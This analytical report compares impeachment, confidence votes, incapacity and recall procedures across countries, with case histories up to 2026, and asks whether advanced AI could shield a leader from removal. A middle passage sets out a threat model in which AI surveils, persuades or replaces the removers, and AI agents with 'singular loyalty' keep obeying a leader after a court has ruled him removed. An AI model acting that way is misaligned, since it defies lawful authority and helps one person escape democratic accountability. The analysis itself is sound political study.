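# Can impeachment and other removal procedures still check a leader who controls advanced AI?

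## How democracies remove a leader before the term ends

A removal procedure is any lawful way to end a leader's tenure before the term expires. Democracies have four main kinds: impeachment, the confidence vote, the incapacity procedure and recall. They differ in who may start them, what the leader must have done and how many votes they require, but all need people willing to act against a sitting leader. This report uses "removers" for the people whose votes or rulings decide a removal, chiefly legislators and judges. Removal also depends on officials, soldiers and police treating the result as binding.

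Advanced AI matters here because of that dependence on people. The term covers AI systems that can do much of the work of skilled officials, analysts and persuaders, including as agents that act over many steps. A leader who controlled such systems might need fewer people and might have more control over those who remained. How much that would matter depends on what the people involved in each procedure have to do.

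### The four procedures

Impeachment is a formal accusation by a legislature that can lead to removal from office after a further vote or a court ruling. People often confuse the accusation with the removal. The US House of Representatives impeached President Bill Clinton in 1998, but the Senate acquitted him and he served out his term.

Impeachment began in England, where Parliament used it against the king's ministers. In 1386 the Earl of Suffolk became the first official to lose office that way. Britain has not used it since 1806, because by then Parliament had a simpler way to hold ministers accountable. Hudson (2020), in *High Crimes and Misdemeanors*, traces how cabinet government, in which ministers answer to Parliament, replaced impeachment in Britain at about the time the Americans were adopting it.

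Through a confidence vote, a parliament can dismiss a prime minister on political grounds without having to prove wrongdoing, usually by simple majority. Jamaica's constitution explicitly lets the House of Representatives vote to revoke the prime minister's appointment, while in Canada, as Hudson notes, the power is unwritten. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, so a majority that opposes the chancellor but cannot agree on a replacement cannot remove them.

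An incapacity procedure transfers power when illness or injury leaves a leader unable to do the job. Most constitutions involve doctors at some point. *Removal of Presidents* (Abebe, 2022), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA for constitution drafters, gives Kenya's procedure as an elaborate example. A quarter of the National Assembly can propose an inquiry, and a majority can order one. The chief justice then sets up a tribunal of three doctors, an advocate and a person the president nominates, which has 14 days to report. If the tribunal finds the president incapable, a majority of the Assembly must still ratify the finding.

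If an incapacity clause doesn't require medical evidence, legislators can use it to remove a president with fewer votes than impeachment needs. In 1997, opponents of Ecuador's president, Abdalá Bucaram, lacked the two-thirds of Congress needed to impeach him. They instead declared him mentally incapacitated, which took only a majority, and won by 44 votes to 34. Bucaram was erratic, but by no reasonable definition incapacitated. Ecuador's present constitution requires both a certificate from specialist physicians and a two-thirds vote. Peru's constitution allows removal for "moral incapacity", a broader ground that it does not define, and Abebe blames that vagueness for much of the country's recent run of unfinished presidencies.

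A recall lets voters decide whether to remove a leader, and it requires no grounds. Recall of presidents is rare outside Latin America. In Ecuador, 15 per cent of registered voters can demand a recall referendum, except in the first or last year of a term. In Venezuela the threshold is 20 per cent, and voters must wait until the midpoint of the term. At least a quarter of the Venezuelan electorate must then turn out, and the votes for removal must at least equal the votes that elected the president, so a president elected with more votes is harder to recall. In Egypt and Iceland, parliament calls the referendum, and if voters side with the president, the legislators lose their seats and face a new election.

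### Why presidents are harder to remove than prime ministers

A prime minister holds office only while a parliamentary majority supports them, and that majority can withdraw its support on any sitting day. A directly elected president has a separate mandate from the voters for a fixed term. A legislature that removes a president overrules the electorate, so constitutions treat removal as an exception that needs justifying. They require a stated ground, a supermajority, and often the consent of a second body, such as another chamber or a court. Political scientists call each body whose consent is required a veto point, and Abebe considers both veto points and the required majorities when judging how hard a constitution makes removal.

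Party interest also makes a prime minister easier to remove than a president. A governing party can replace its prime minister with another of its own members and keep governing. If it turns against its own president, it admits that it chose badly and risks a split, since the president may leave and take supporters along.

South Africa's constitution has both kinds of rule. Parliament elects the president, and a majority of the National Assembly can force the president to resign through a no-confidence vote without giving reasons. Removal for serious misconduct, a serious breach of the law or inability to do the job needs a two-thirds vote, and a president removed for wrongdoing automatically loses the benefits of the office and may not hold public office again. Jacob Zuma resigned in February 2018 without either vote, after the governing African National Congress withdrew its support, and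 Cyril Ramaphosa of the same party replaced him. A party can force out a leader who depends on its support to stay in office far more easily than one elected directly by voters.

### Impeachment from accusation to confirmation

Abebe divides impeachment into initiation, approval and, in some countries, confirmation.

The legislature usually starts the removal process, and a minority of its members can often do so. Albania requires a quarter of the members and Ecuador a third. This is partly so that an opposition that cannot win the final vote can still draw public attention to the president's conduct. South Korea is stricter and requires a majority of all members before the Assembly considers the motion. In Kazakhstan, deputies who accuse the president of treason lose their seats if the accusation fails, which deters frivolous charges and presumably most serious ones too.

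The approval vote matters most, and it usually requires a two-thirds majority, so a president needs only slightly more than a third of the members to survive. A legislative shield is a bloc of loyal legislators large enough to keep a removal vote from reaching its threshold. In the 100-member US Senate, that takes 34 senators if everyone votes. In Brazil's 81-member Senate, it takes 28.

The number of votes required can depend on whether absent members count. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present, so if ten stay away, 60 votes are enough to convict. South Korea, Tanzania and the Philippines require two-thirds of all members, so an absence helps the president as much as a no vote.

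Constitutions also differ on whether legislators vote in secret. Ghana and France require a secret ballot, while Gabon and Madagascar require a public one. Open voting lets constituents hold their representatives to account, but it also lets the president punish them for their votes. Abebe points out that the danger of reprisal is greatest for members of the president's own party, whose votes usually decide the outcome. South Africa's constitution specifies neither method, and in 2017 its Constitutional Court ruled that the speaker of the Assembly could order a secret ballot in a vote on removing Zuma but did not have to.

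Where constitutions required the removal of a head of state to be confirmed in 2017, courts and constitutional councils most often had a say. They had one in 61 countries, compared with 50 for lower houses and 12 for the public in a referendum. The point at which judges step in varies. South Korea's court rules last. In The Gambia, a tribunal investigates midway through the process, and the legislature then votes on its finding. In Indonesia, the case goes from the lower house to the Constitutional Court, back to the lower house and then to a second chamber. Benin uses a mixed court of judges and legislators.

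A court known for its independence makes the verdict easier for the losing side to accept, but it is also one more body that can block a removal. In 2004, South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, but the Constitutional Court reinstated him, holding that even a well-founded charge justifies removal only if the breach of law is grave. Where politicians vote last, as in The Gambia, a president whom judges have found guilty can still stay in office.

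### What counts as a ground

By 2017, 149 national constitutions set out a way to remove a head of state. Many list several grounds, so the shares in each column add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Ground for removal | All 149 constitutions | 68 presidential and semi-presidential democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Committing a crime | 59% | 63% |
| Breaching the constitution | 46% | 28% |
| Being unable to serve | 37% | 28% |
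| Treason | 34% | 28% |
| General dissatisfaction | 13% | 10% |
| Any other ground | 19% | 15% |

"General dissatisfaction" includes clauses such as Ghana's, which covers conduct that brings the presidency into disrepute or harms the economy. Only about one in ten of these democracies' constitutions has such a clause. Nearly everywhere else, those seeking removal must allege that the president did something specific or is too ill to serve.

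The American ground for removal, "high Crimes and Misdemeanors", is hard to classify in this scheme. Hudson found no other national constitution that uses the full phrase as a ground for removal, and only three (those of the Marshall Islands, Palau and the Philippines) that borrow the "high crimes" part. The meaning of the full phrase has been in dispute since the first presidential impeachment. Most American scholars think it covers abuses of power that break no criminal statute, but presidents facing impeachment have generally argued that it does not.

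Abebe reports no evidence that vague grounds for removal have led to more frequent impeachment proceedings, and suggests that such grounds can help a country out of a deadlock when a president has lost the support needed to govern. Specific grounds, however, give a president's defenders an argument against removal. George Simion, leader of Romania's AUR party, called for the suspension of President Nicuşor Dan over Dan's choice of a prime minister. In *The Romanian Constitution, the flaw in Simion's plan*, Marinescu judged that the attempt would fail because picking a nominee was not among the situations the constitution provides for.

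### Six constitutions compared

The table compares five presidential or semi-presidential systems with Germany's parliamentary one. Ecuador and Romania each have two removal procedures with different rules. The South Korean entries come from the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), and the Romanian ones from Abebe's summary of articles 95 to 98.

| Country | Grounds | Majorities | Role of courts | Suspension during the process | Successor |
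|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treason, bribery, other high crimes and misdemeanors | House: simple majority. Senate: two-thirds of those present | Chief justice presides over the Senate trial; courts do not review the result | None | Vice president, for the rest of the term |
| South Korea | Breach of the constitution or other laws in official duties | Majority of all Assembly members to propose, two-thirds of all members to pass | Constitutional Court decides; at least six justices must agree | From the Assembly's vote until the court's ruling | Prime minister acts; election within 60 days |
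| Brazil | "Crimes of responsibility", including offences against probity and the budget law | Two-thirds of the Chamber of Deputies, then two-thirds of the Senate | Chief justice presides over the Senate trial; the Supreme Court tries ordinary crimes itself | From the start of the Senate proceeding, for up to 180 days | Vice president, for the rest of the term |
| Ecuador, art. 129 | Crimes against state security; bribery, embezzlement and similar; genocide, torture and similar | One-third of the Assembly to request, two-thirds to remove | Constitutional Court must first admit the charge | None | Vice president, for the rest of the term |
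| Ecuador, art. 130 | Exceeding the office's powers; severe political crisis or internal unrest | Two-thirds; once per legislative period, in the first three years | Court must rule first on exceeding powers, but not on a crisis | None | Vice president, until early elections for president and Assembly |
| Romania, serious offences | Serious offences that violate the constitution | One-third of Parliament to propose, majority to suspend, then a referendum within 30 days | Parliament consults the Constitutional Court | From Parliament's vote until the referendum | Senate president acts; election within three months |
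| Romania, treason | High treason | Majority of Parliament to propose, two-thirds to impeach | High Court of Cassation and Justice decides | From Parliament's vote until the judgment | Senate president acts; election within three months |
| Germany (chancellor) | None needed | Majority of all Bundestag members, who elect the successor in the same vote | None | Not applicable | The person the Bundestag has elected |

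Countries differ on whether a president keeps power during removal proceedings. South Korean and Romanian presidents lose the powers of the office as soon as the legislature votes against them. An American president keeps all of them until the Senate convicts, including command of the armed forces and the power to dismiss most potential witnesses. Abebe's reason for suspending a president is to prevent tampering with the process. But suspension also lets a legislature with a weak case keep a president from governing for months. Brazil limits the suspension to 180 days, after which the president returns to work even if the Senate trial is still going on.

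Removal can also depend on who chose the judges. South Korea's president formally appoints all nine constitutional justices but freely chooses only three. The Assembly selects another three, and the chief justice of the Supreme Court nominates the rest. Removal takes six votes, so on a full bench the three justices the president freely chooses cannot block it without a fourth.

Succession rules affect who wants a leader removed. In the United States and Brazil, the vice president gains the office outright. In Ecuador, legislators who remove a president on political grounds under Article 130 risk their own seats, because the removal triggers elections for both the legislature and the presidency. The American arrangement is the less common one. Abebe cites a finding that 74 per cent of presidential and semi-presidential constitutions call for early elections after a removal.

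### The 25th Amendment

The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution provides a second route. Section 3 lets a president hand over power voluntarily. Joe Biden briefly transferred power to Vice President Kamala Harris this way during a medical procedure in November 2021. Section 4 sets out the steps for when a president cannot or will not hand over power.

1. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet tell the leaders of both houses of Congress in writing that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president takes over at once as acting president. Congress may by law name another body to stand in for the cabinet, but has not done so.
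2. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists. If the vice president and a cabinet majority do nothing for four days, the president takes the powers back.
3. If they repeat their declaration within those four days, Congress has to decide. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and it has 21 days to vote.
4. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses agree that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise the president resumes.

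If the president contests a declaration of incapacity under the 25th Amendment, keeping the president from power takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Impeachment and conviction take 218 and 67. The amendment therefore needs 72 more House votes, as well as the support of the vice president and a majority of a cabinet that the president appointed and can dismiss. The president also stays in office, without its powers, and can send Congress a new declaration of fitness at any time. No stage requires a medical finding. The amendment suits a president in a coma. It is harder to use than impeachment against a president who is awake and objecting, though critics sometimes propose it as an alternative to impeachment in that case.

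### What removal needs

These procedures differ, but in practice removal requires the same four conditions. Somebody has to expose the leader's conduct. The leader has to lose support among the public and, above all, among allied legislators. The authorised body has to decide against the leader. Officials, soldiers and police then have to comply with that decision and take orders from the successor. A confidence vote requires less exposure, because obvious public failure is sufficient grounds, but legislators still have to know what the government has been doing.

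South Korea met all four conditions in 2016 and 2017. It emerged that President Park Geun-hye had been taking instructions from a private confidante, Choi Soon-sil, who was extorting money from big companies. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Seoul, and several members of Park's own party turned against her. The National Assembly impeached her by the required two-thirds, and in March 2017 the Constitutional Court upheld three of the charges and removed her. The state complied with the process throughout. The prime minister, Hwang Kyo-ahn, ran the government from the day of the Assembly's vote, and in May voters elected a new president, Moon Jae-in. The court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol under the same rules in 2025.

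Park never controlled enough of the people involved in that sequence to stop it. The argument that advanced AI could protect a leader from removal starts from this fact and has four premises.

1. Removal needs all four conditions: exposure, loss of support, a decision and compliance.
2. Each condition rests on people whom the leader cannot fully control.
3. Advanced AI lets the leader watch those people, sway them or replace them.
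4. The AI will obey the leader.

So removal fails.

The first two premises are claims about politics, and a long record of attempted removals provides evidence about them. The third combines three uses of AI: watching, swaying and replacing. Watching means surveillance that can identify a journalist's source, or legislators who are considering defecting, before they act. Swaying means persuasion that maintains the leader's support after the facts become public. Replacing means an automated bureaucracy, in which AI agents do work that officials or security personnel used to do, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.

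The fourth premise is that the AI systems have a singular loyalty, a disposition to obey one person rather than the law or the office. How much the argument depends on this premise varies with how the AI is used. Software that sorts intercepted messages can serve a leader without ever receiving an order that is unlawful on its face. But an agent that has taken over a police commander's work would have to keep obeying the old president after a court had ruled that there was a new one.

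Because removal needs all four conditions, a leader who wants to stay has to block only one. In the US Senate, the leader's AI would only have to keep 34 senators from voting to convict, rather than win over a whole country or replace a whole army.

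## How often removal succeeds

Even without AI, presidents survive most attempts to remove them. Between 1990 and 2018, legislators in 61 countries made at least 210 proposals to impeach a head of state. They targeted 128 people, and impeachment removed ten of them.

### From proposals to removals

Few attempts reached a vote. The table below grades them on a scale from the political scientist Young Hun Kim. At the lowest level, a party or a group of legislators publicly declares that it will seek impeachment. (Kim ignored rumours and calls by a single deputy.) The higher levels are, in order, formal moves such as gathering signatures or submitting a motion to a committee, a vote that fails, and a vote that passes and authorises a trial. The last two rows give outcomes.

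| How far the attempt got | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some deputies proposed impeachment | 34 | 80 | 30 | 144 |
| Deputies tried and failed to get it onto the agenda | 22 | 37 | 10 | 69 |
| The legislature voted and the motion failed | 3 | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| The legislature passed an impeachment vote | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| The head of state left before the process ended | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
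| Impeachment removed the head of state | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The table doesn't support a success rate of about 5 per cent, which is what dividing ten by 210 would give. The total of 210 comes from the first two rows only, and it is unclear how far the later rows overlap with them. It is also not always clear where one attempt ends and the next begins. The share of years is a safer measure. Removals occurred in well under half of one per cent of the country-years in which an impeachment could have happened. Attempts are much more common. In the new presidential democracies of 1974 to 2003, nearly a quarter of presidents faced at least one.

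The number of proposals also depends on how much legislators risk by making them. A member of the US House can introduce an impeachment resolution to please supporters and face no consequences when it fails, and almost every recent president has faced one. Ukraine's legislators made 25 proposals between 1990 and 2018, Nigeria's made 17 and South Korea's made 13.

### Resignations and deterrence

Counting only completed removals understates the effect of impeachment, because some presidents leave before they can be removed. Nine heads of state did so between 1990 and 2018, and including them nearly doubles the worldwide total of ten removals by impeachment. *To Impeach or Not to Impeach* (Arana Araya, 2019) lists ten Latin American presidents since 1978 whom a congress removed by impeachment or a declaration of incapacity, or who resigned to avoid removal. Only five of them are included in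 the worldwide total. One of the other five, Otto Pérez Molina of Guatemala, resigned in September 2015, a day after Congress voted unanimously to lift his immunity from prosecution. Investigators suspected him of taking part in a scheme in which businesses paid bribes to avoid customs duties, and he was arrested soon after he resigned.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because the data don't show when fear of impeachment stops a president from abusing power. Arana Araya concedes that nobody can know how many abuses the threat has prevented. Rare removals are therefore as consistent with a threat that presidents ignore as with one so effective that legislatures seldom need to carry it out.

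But deterrence depends on the leader believing that removal could happen, so it can't make up for a removal procedure that has stopped working. An American president who is sure that 34 senators will vote to acquit has little to fear from the Senate, however badly the president behaves. If AI could guarantee those votes, it would remove the deterrent too.

### Where the ten removals happened

The next table shows how democratic each country was two years before and two years after its president's removal. The scores come from the Polity index, which runs from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (complete democracy). By convention, a country scoring 6 or more counts as a democracy.

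| Country | Year | President | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1992 | Fernando Collor | 8 | 8 |
| Venezuela | 1993 | Carlos Andrés Pérez | 9 | 8 |
| Madagascar | 1996 | Albert Zafy | 9 | 7 |
| Peru | 2000 | Alberto Fujimori | 1 | 9 |
| Philippines | 2001 | Joseph Estrada | 8 | 8 |
| Indonesia | 2001 | Abdurrahman Wahid | 6 | 6 |
| Lithuania | 2004 | Rolandas Paksas | 10 | 10 |
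| Paraguay | 2012 | Fernando Lugo | 8 | 9 |
| Brazil | 2016 | Dilma Rousseff | 8 | 8 |
| South Korea | 2017 | Park Geun-hye | 8 | 8 |

Nine of the ten countries scored 6 or more beforehand. The exception is Peru, where Congress removed Fujimori only after a corruption scandal had driven him out of the country.

So nearly all of this evidence concerns presidents who did not control the legislature or courts. An entrenched leader is an elected leader who has gained lasting control over the legislature, courts, media or electoral rules meant to check the office. Only one of the ten cases involved such a leader, and that president had already fled, so it is very weak evidence of how entrenched leaders fare. The number of attempts is also a poor guide, because legislators under an entrenched leader may not try. Russian deputies made 13 attempts in the 1990s and none between Vladimir Putin's arrival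 in power and 2018. A table of impeachment attempts does not distinguish those years from years in which everyone was content with the president.

Polity is also a coarse measure. A country can keep a score of 8 for some time while its president packs a court or buys up television stations, so a few of the nine may have been less democratic than their scores suggest. But none of them resembled the regime Fujimori had built.

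### What predicts removal

In most successful removals, the president was unpopular, the opposition controlled the legislature, and some members of the president's own party defected. Kim's statistical study of directly elected presidents in the new democracies of 1974 to 2003 helps to separate these factors. It explains how far an attempt got on the four-step scale, which measures danger to the president rather than removal itself.

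Attempts went further against presidents who were caught up in scandal, had strong powers such as appointment, or faced protests aimed at them personally. Demonstrations and strikes against government policy in general had no detectable effect. Kim could not rule out that some deputies had stirred up the protests against the president to pressure their colleagues.

Having many legislators from their own party protected presidents, but having coalition partners in the legislature did not, probably because allies from other parties leave when a president gets into trouble. Press freedom also made no difference, which is surprising because removal depends on exposing wrongdoing. This may be because Kim's model already includes scandals, and a free press would hurt presidents mainly by uncovering scandals. The result doesn't show that a leader would gain nothing by silencing the press.

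Pérez-Liñán argues in *Building a Legislative Shield* (2009) that even presidents besieged by accusations and protests may escape impeachment if they can rely on loyal legislators. In Brazil, Michel Temer, the vice president who replaced Rousseff in 2016, was more directly implicated in corruption than she had been and at least as unpopular. In 2017, the Chamber of Deputies twice refused to let the Supreme Court try him. His coalition held together, and he served out the term.

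A shield also depends on what happens outside the legislature. Pérez-Liñán (2018), in *A Two-Level Theory of Presidential Instability*, extends the argument to the interaction between legislators and social movements, and points out that these forces sometimes combine to bring a president down and at other times resist the fall. Crowds in the street can persuade wavering legislators to defect, or to stay loyal if the crowds support the president.

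Defection is rarer than outsiders tend to expect. In purely presidential systems, the only known case of a party with a legislative majority voting against its own president was in Paraguay in 1999, when the Chamber of Deputies impeached Raúl Cubas Grau. He resigned just before the Senate would have removed him. Usually a handful of members break away, and the president may be able to punish them. When members of Ranasinghe Premadasa's party backed a motion to impeach him in Sri Lanka in 1991, he expelled the dissidents from the party. Under the constitution, they also lost their seats in Parliament.

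### Brazil, Paraguay and South Korea

The charges in the three most recent removals in the table varied widely in seriousness, but the presidents' political positions varied much less.

Dilma Rousseff narrowly won re-election in 2014, just as an investigation called Operation Car Wash was exposing vast corruption around Brazil's state oil company. Investigators found no evidence that she was personally involved. The charge against her concerned the budget. Her government had used accounting tricks to hide the state of its finances and had spent money without Congress's approval. Earlier governments had used similar tricks, and many analysts thought the case mainly partisan. But the economy was stagnating, Rousseff's popularity had collapsed, and a coalition partner, the second-largest party in the Chamber, turned against her. The Chamber impeached her by 367 votes to 137, and the Senate removed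 her by 61 to 20. In a separate vote, the Senate declined to ban her from public office, which suggests that some senators who voted to remove her may not have considered her offence grave.

President Fernando Lugo of Paraguay had almost no protection from removal, because his own alliance had won only two of the 80 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and none of the 45 in the Senate. He governed with the support of the Liberals, whose member Federico Franco was vice president and would succeed him if he was removed. On 15 June 2012, a clash between police and landless farmers killed 17 people. The Liberals resigned from the cabinet, and on 21 June the Chamber impeached Lugo by 76 votes to 1, for "bad performance in office" rather than for any crime. The next day, the Senate gave him two hours to present a defence and removed him by 39 votes to 4. Neighbouring governments called it an institutional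 coup, and the regional bloc Mercosur suspended Paraguay until it had held elections.

The evidence against Park Geun-hye was the strongest of the three cases, but evidence alone would not have removed her. Impeachment needed 200 of the 300 votes in South Korea's National Assembly, and the opposition and independents held 172. The motion passed with 234 votes, so at least 62 must have come from Park's own party. By then her approval rating had fallen to about 4 per cent.

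The case of Roh Moo-hyun shows how much public support can matter under the same rules. After the Assembly impeached him in 2004, his support held up, and his party won a slim majority in a parliamentary election before the court ruled. The court then reinstated him. It gave respectable legal reasons, but the judges also knew the election result.

### Prime ministers and party revolts

These figures are hard to compare with a rate for prime ministers. *Impeachment in Comparative Perspective* (Ginsburg, Huq and Landau, 2024), for example, excludes prime ministers from its survey because parliaments usually discipline them through confidence votes.

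Confidence votes rarely bring down a government either. In the 80 years after 1945, the British House of Commons brought down one prime minister this way, James Callaghan in 1979, by one vote. In the first 75 years of the Federal Republic, Germany's Bundestag removed one chancellor this way, replacing Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl in 1982.

Revolts within the governing party are far more common. Conservative MPs forced out Margaret Thatcher in 1990, and party pressure ended the premierships of Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss between 2019 and 2022. Australian parties replaced their own sitting prime minister four times between 2010 and 2018, while impeachment removed three presidents worldwide over the same period. The confidence vote still matters in these revolts, because a prime minister who has lost the party's support knows that a formal defeat could follow and usually resigns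 first.

Jacob Zuma's fall in South Africa followed the same pattern, although his title was president. The Public Protector, an ombudsman who can investigate the government, found that Zuma had benefited improperly when the state spent about 246 million rand upgrading his private home. Zuma treated the findings as non-binding. In 2016, the Constitutional Court ruled that they were binding and that Parliament had failed in its duty to hold him to account.

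South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, survived a motion of no confidence in August 2017, when the National Assembly rejected it by 198 votes to 177 in a secret ballot. The opposition had only 151 seats, so at least 26 members of Zuma's own party, the African National Congress (ANC), must have voted against him. Four months later the ANC elected a new leader, and in February 2018 it ordered Zuma to resign. The court and the Public Protector had exposed his conduct, but the decision to remove him was made by ANC politicians who wanted to win the next election.

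### Removals since 2018

Peru accounts for most of the removals since that count ended. One reason is that its Congress can remove a president for "moral incapacity", the vague ground described in Section 1, with the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 87 of 130. The other reason is that Peru's recent presidents have had very few loyal legislators.

Pedro Pablo Kuczynski's party held only 11 per cent of the seats in Congress. In December 2017, Congress tried to remove him over payments to his consulting firm from the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht. He survived because 13 opposition legislators, led by Kenji Fujimori, abstained. Three days later, Arana Araya recounts, Kuczynski pardoned Kenji's father, the imprisoned former president Alberto Fujimori. In March 2018, Kenji's sister Keiko released a recording of Kenji's group offering a colleague access to government resources in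 exchange for supporting Kuczynski. With the vote-buying exposed, Kuczynski resigned before Congress could vote again.

His successor, Martín Vizcarra, had no party of his own in Congress, which removed him in November 2020 with 105 votes over bribery allegations that he denied. The public took his side, and two protesters died in the demonstrations that followed. The next president, Manuel Merino, resigned within a week. Congress removed Pedro Castillo in December 2022 after his failed attempt at a self-coup, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power.

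Dina Boluarte, who followed Castillo, survived deep unpopularity until an election was near. Her approval rating was in single figures for long stretches and below 5 per cent for much of 2025, but she stayed in office for almost three years because the main parties in Congress found her useful. In October 2025, with an election six months away and voters furious about crime, those parties abandoned her, and Congress removed her with no votes against. Her successor, José Jerí, lasted four months. He held the presidency only because he was the head of Congress, so in February 2026 Congress could censure him by a simple majority instead of the 87 votes needed to remove a president.

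South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025. Ecuador's president, Guillermo Lasso, cut short his impeachment trial in May 2023 by using a constitutional power to dissolve the Assembly, which also triggered an early presidential election that he did not contest. He belongs with the presidents who left before the process ended, although the legislators lost their jobs as well.

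### Does removal damage democracy?

Removal is rare, but the Polity scores give little evidence that it weakens a democracy when it happens. After the ten removals, six countries had the same score as before, two had a higher one and two a lower one, and all ten counted as democracies two years later. Failed attempts look similarly harmless. At least twenty impeachment motions since 1990 fell short in a vote, and only one, in the Central African Republic in 2002, was followed by a steep decline.

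Two years is a short time, however. Venezuela lost one point after Congress removed Carlos Andrés Pérez in 1993. Six years later, Hugo Chávez took office and began to dismantle the country's democracy. In Ecuador, none of the three elected presidents who followed Abdalá Bucaram finished a term. Rousseff's removal left Brazil with a discredited successor, and in 2018 voters chose Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist. Peru had eight presidents between July 2016 and February 2026.

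Arana Araya counts such instability as a real harm but argues that democracies survive it, and that properly used impeachments can save them from would-be autocrats. Venezuela fits this argument poorly because its democracy did not survive. But to blame Pérez's removal for that, one would have to believe that Chávez would have lost, or never run, if Pérez had finished his term, and by 1993 the country had already been through riots and two attempted coups. The same problem affects every case here, because legislatures remove presidents in bad times and nobody can observe what would have happened if the president had stayed. Ten cases cannot settle the question, but they do make it hard to argue that removal is usually ruinous.

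### The United States

The Senate has held impeachment trials for three American presidents, one of them twice, and has never removed one from office. The eight people it has convicted were all federal judges.

| President | House vote | Main charge | Closest Senate vote to convict | Votes short | Votes to convict from the president's party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson | 1868 | Dismissing the secretary of war in breach of a statute | 35–19 | 1 | 0 |
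| Bill Clinton | 1998 | Perjury and obstruction of justice | 50–50 | 17 | 0 |
| Donald Trump | 2019 | Abuse of power and obstruction of Congress | 48–52 | 19 | 1 |
| Donald Trump | 2021 | Incitement of insurrection | 57–43 | 10 | 7 |

Clinton's approval ratings stayed high throughout, and no Democratic senator had a reason to vote to convict him. At Trump's first trial, Mitt Romney was the only Republican to vote for conviction, and he did so on only one of the two charges (Bickerton, 2026, *Could Trump be impeached if Democrats win midterms?*). The second trial came after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Trump had left office by the time it began, so it was partly a vote on whether he could run again.

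Richard Nixon is the only president forced from office by the threat of impeachment. In August 1974, after the Supreme Court had made him release a recording that proved his part in the Watergate cover-up, Republican leaders told him that he no longer had the votes to survive in the Senate. He resigned before the full House had voted. His case doesn't appear in a tally of Senate convictions, but it is the best American evidence that the Senate support protecting a president can collapse within days once proof appears.

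Trump has faced further impeachment attempts in his second term. On 24 August 2026, Al Green (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, filed a resolution that accused Trump of letting immigration agencies assault civilians and cover up killings. The House tabled it on 15 September, which kills a resolution without a vote on its substance. The vote was 232 to 147, with 47 members voting "present", according to CBS News' *House kills Rep. Al Green's resolution to impeach Trump* (2026). Some Democrats voted with the Republicans. Solender (2026), in *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help*, reported that some of them were privately angry at Green for distracting from the party's message before the midterm elections.

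An attempt to impeach the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, came much closer. The House blocked it on 10 November by 211 votes to 204. Its sponsor, Thomas Massie, is a Republican. *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January* (Popli, 2026) points out that Democrats could revive it once they control the House.

Green then filed three new articles of impeachment against Trump over the war with Iran, accusing him of starting it on 28 February without authorisation from Congress, continuing it against Congress's wishes, and ignoring the legal deadlines for ending it. In June, the House had voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 for a withdrawal, but the measure was not binding. Frank (2026), in *Democrat introduces Trump impeachment articles over Iran war*, reported that Green's office expected a floor vote on 9 December.

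An obvious objection to these efforts is that the Senate, which has acquitted Trump twice, would probably do so again. Green replies in *Impeaching President Donald J. Trump for high crimes and misdemeanors* that the Constitution does not require the House to secure the votes of two-thirds of the Senate before it impeaches. Green is right about the law, but the political case for going ahead without those votes is more doubtful, because a president can present an acquittal as vindication.

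Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, when they will be able to impeach Trump without any Republican votes. Trump told the *Washington Examiner* that he was "not at all" worried (Datoc, 2026, *Trump 'not at all' worried about impeachment after Democrat wins*). One likely reason is that conviction takes 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators take part. Democrats had 47 seats before the election and needed 51 for a majority. With 51, they would need 16 Republican votes to convict, and one fewer for each additional seat. Nate Silver's final forecast gave Democrats an edge in seven Republican-held seats and rated three more as very close. Winning all ten would still have left them needing 10 Republican votes. The most senators who have ever voted to convict a president of their own party is seven.

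## How entrenched leaders disable the bodies that could remove them

Legislators' protection of a leader is normally temporary, because they can change their minds or be voted out, but entrenched leaders make it last. Political scientists call the usual route to entrenchment executive aggrandizement. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) describes elected leaders who use existing institutions to weaken the checks on them step by step, usually while presenting each step as a reform. Because aggrandizement, unlike a coup, often has no known date, legislators and judges may still be debating whether to act when they lose the power to do so.

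### Popular, entrenched or autocratic

A leader can be safe from removal because of popularity, entrenchment or autocracy, and these are hard to tell apart while the leader is doing well. One useful test is what would happen if public support collapsed. A popular leader would then be in danger of removal. Bill Clinton survived his 1999 impeachment trial partly because voters liked him, but the Senate that acquitted him could have convicted him. An entrenched leader would probably stay in office until the next election but could lose that election, while an autocrat faces no election that could end the regime.

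Many entrenched leaders practice what the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call "competitive authoritarianism," a term McMillan and Zoido (2004) borrow in *How to Subvert Democracy*. In such a regime, the incumbent breaks the rules so badly that the country no longer meets the minimum standards of democracy, but the opposition can still use elections and courts to mount a serious challenge.

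Nayib Bukele of El Salvador is a hard case because he is both very popular and entrenched. He won the presidency in 2019, and in February 2021 his party won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly. On 1 May, the new Assembly's first day, deputies dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, and chose replacements the same night. In September the new judges ruled that a president could seek immediate re-election, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. Bukele won again in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3.

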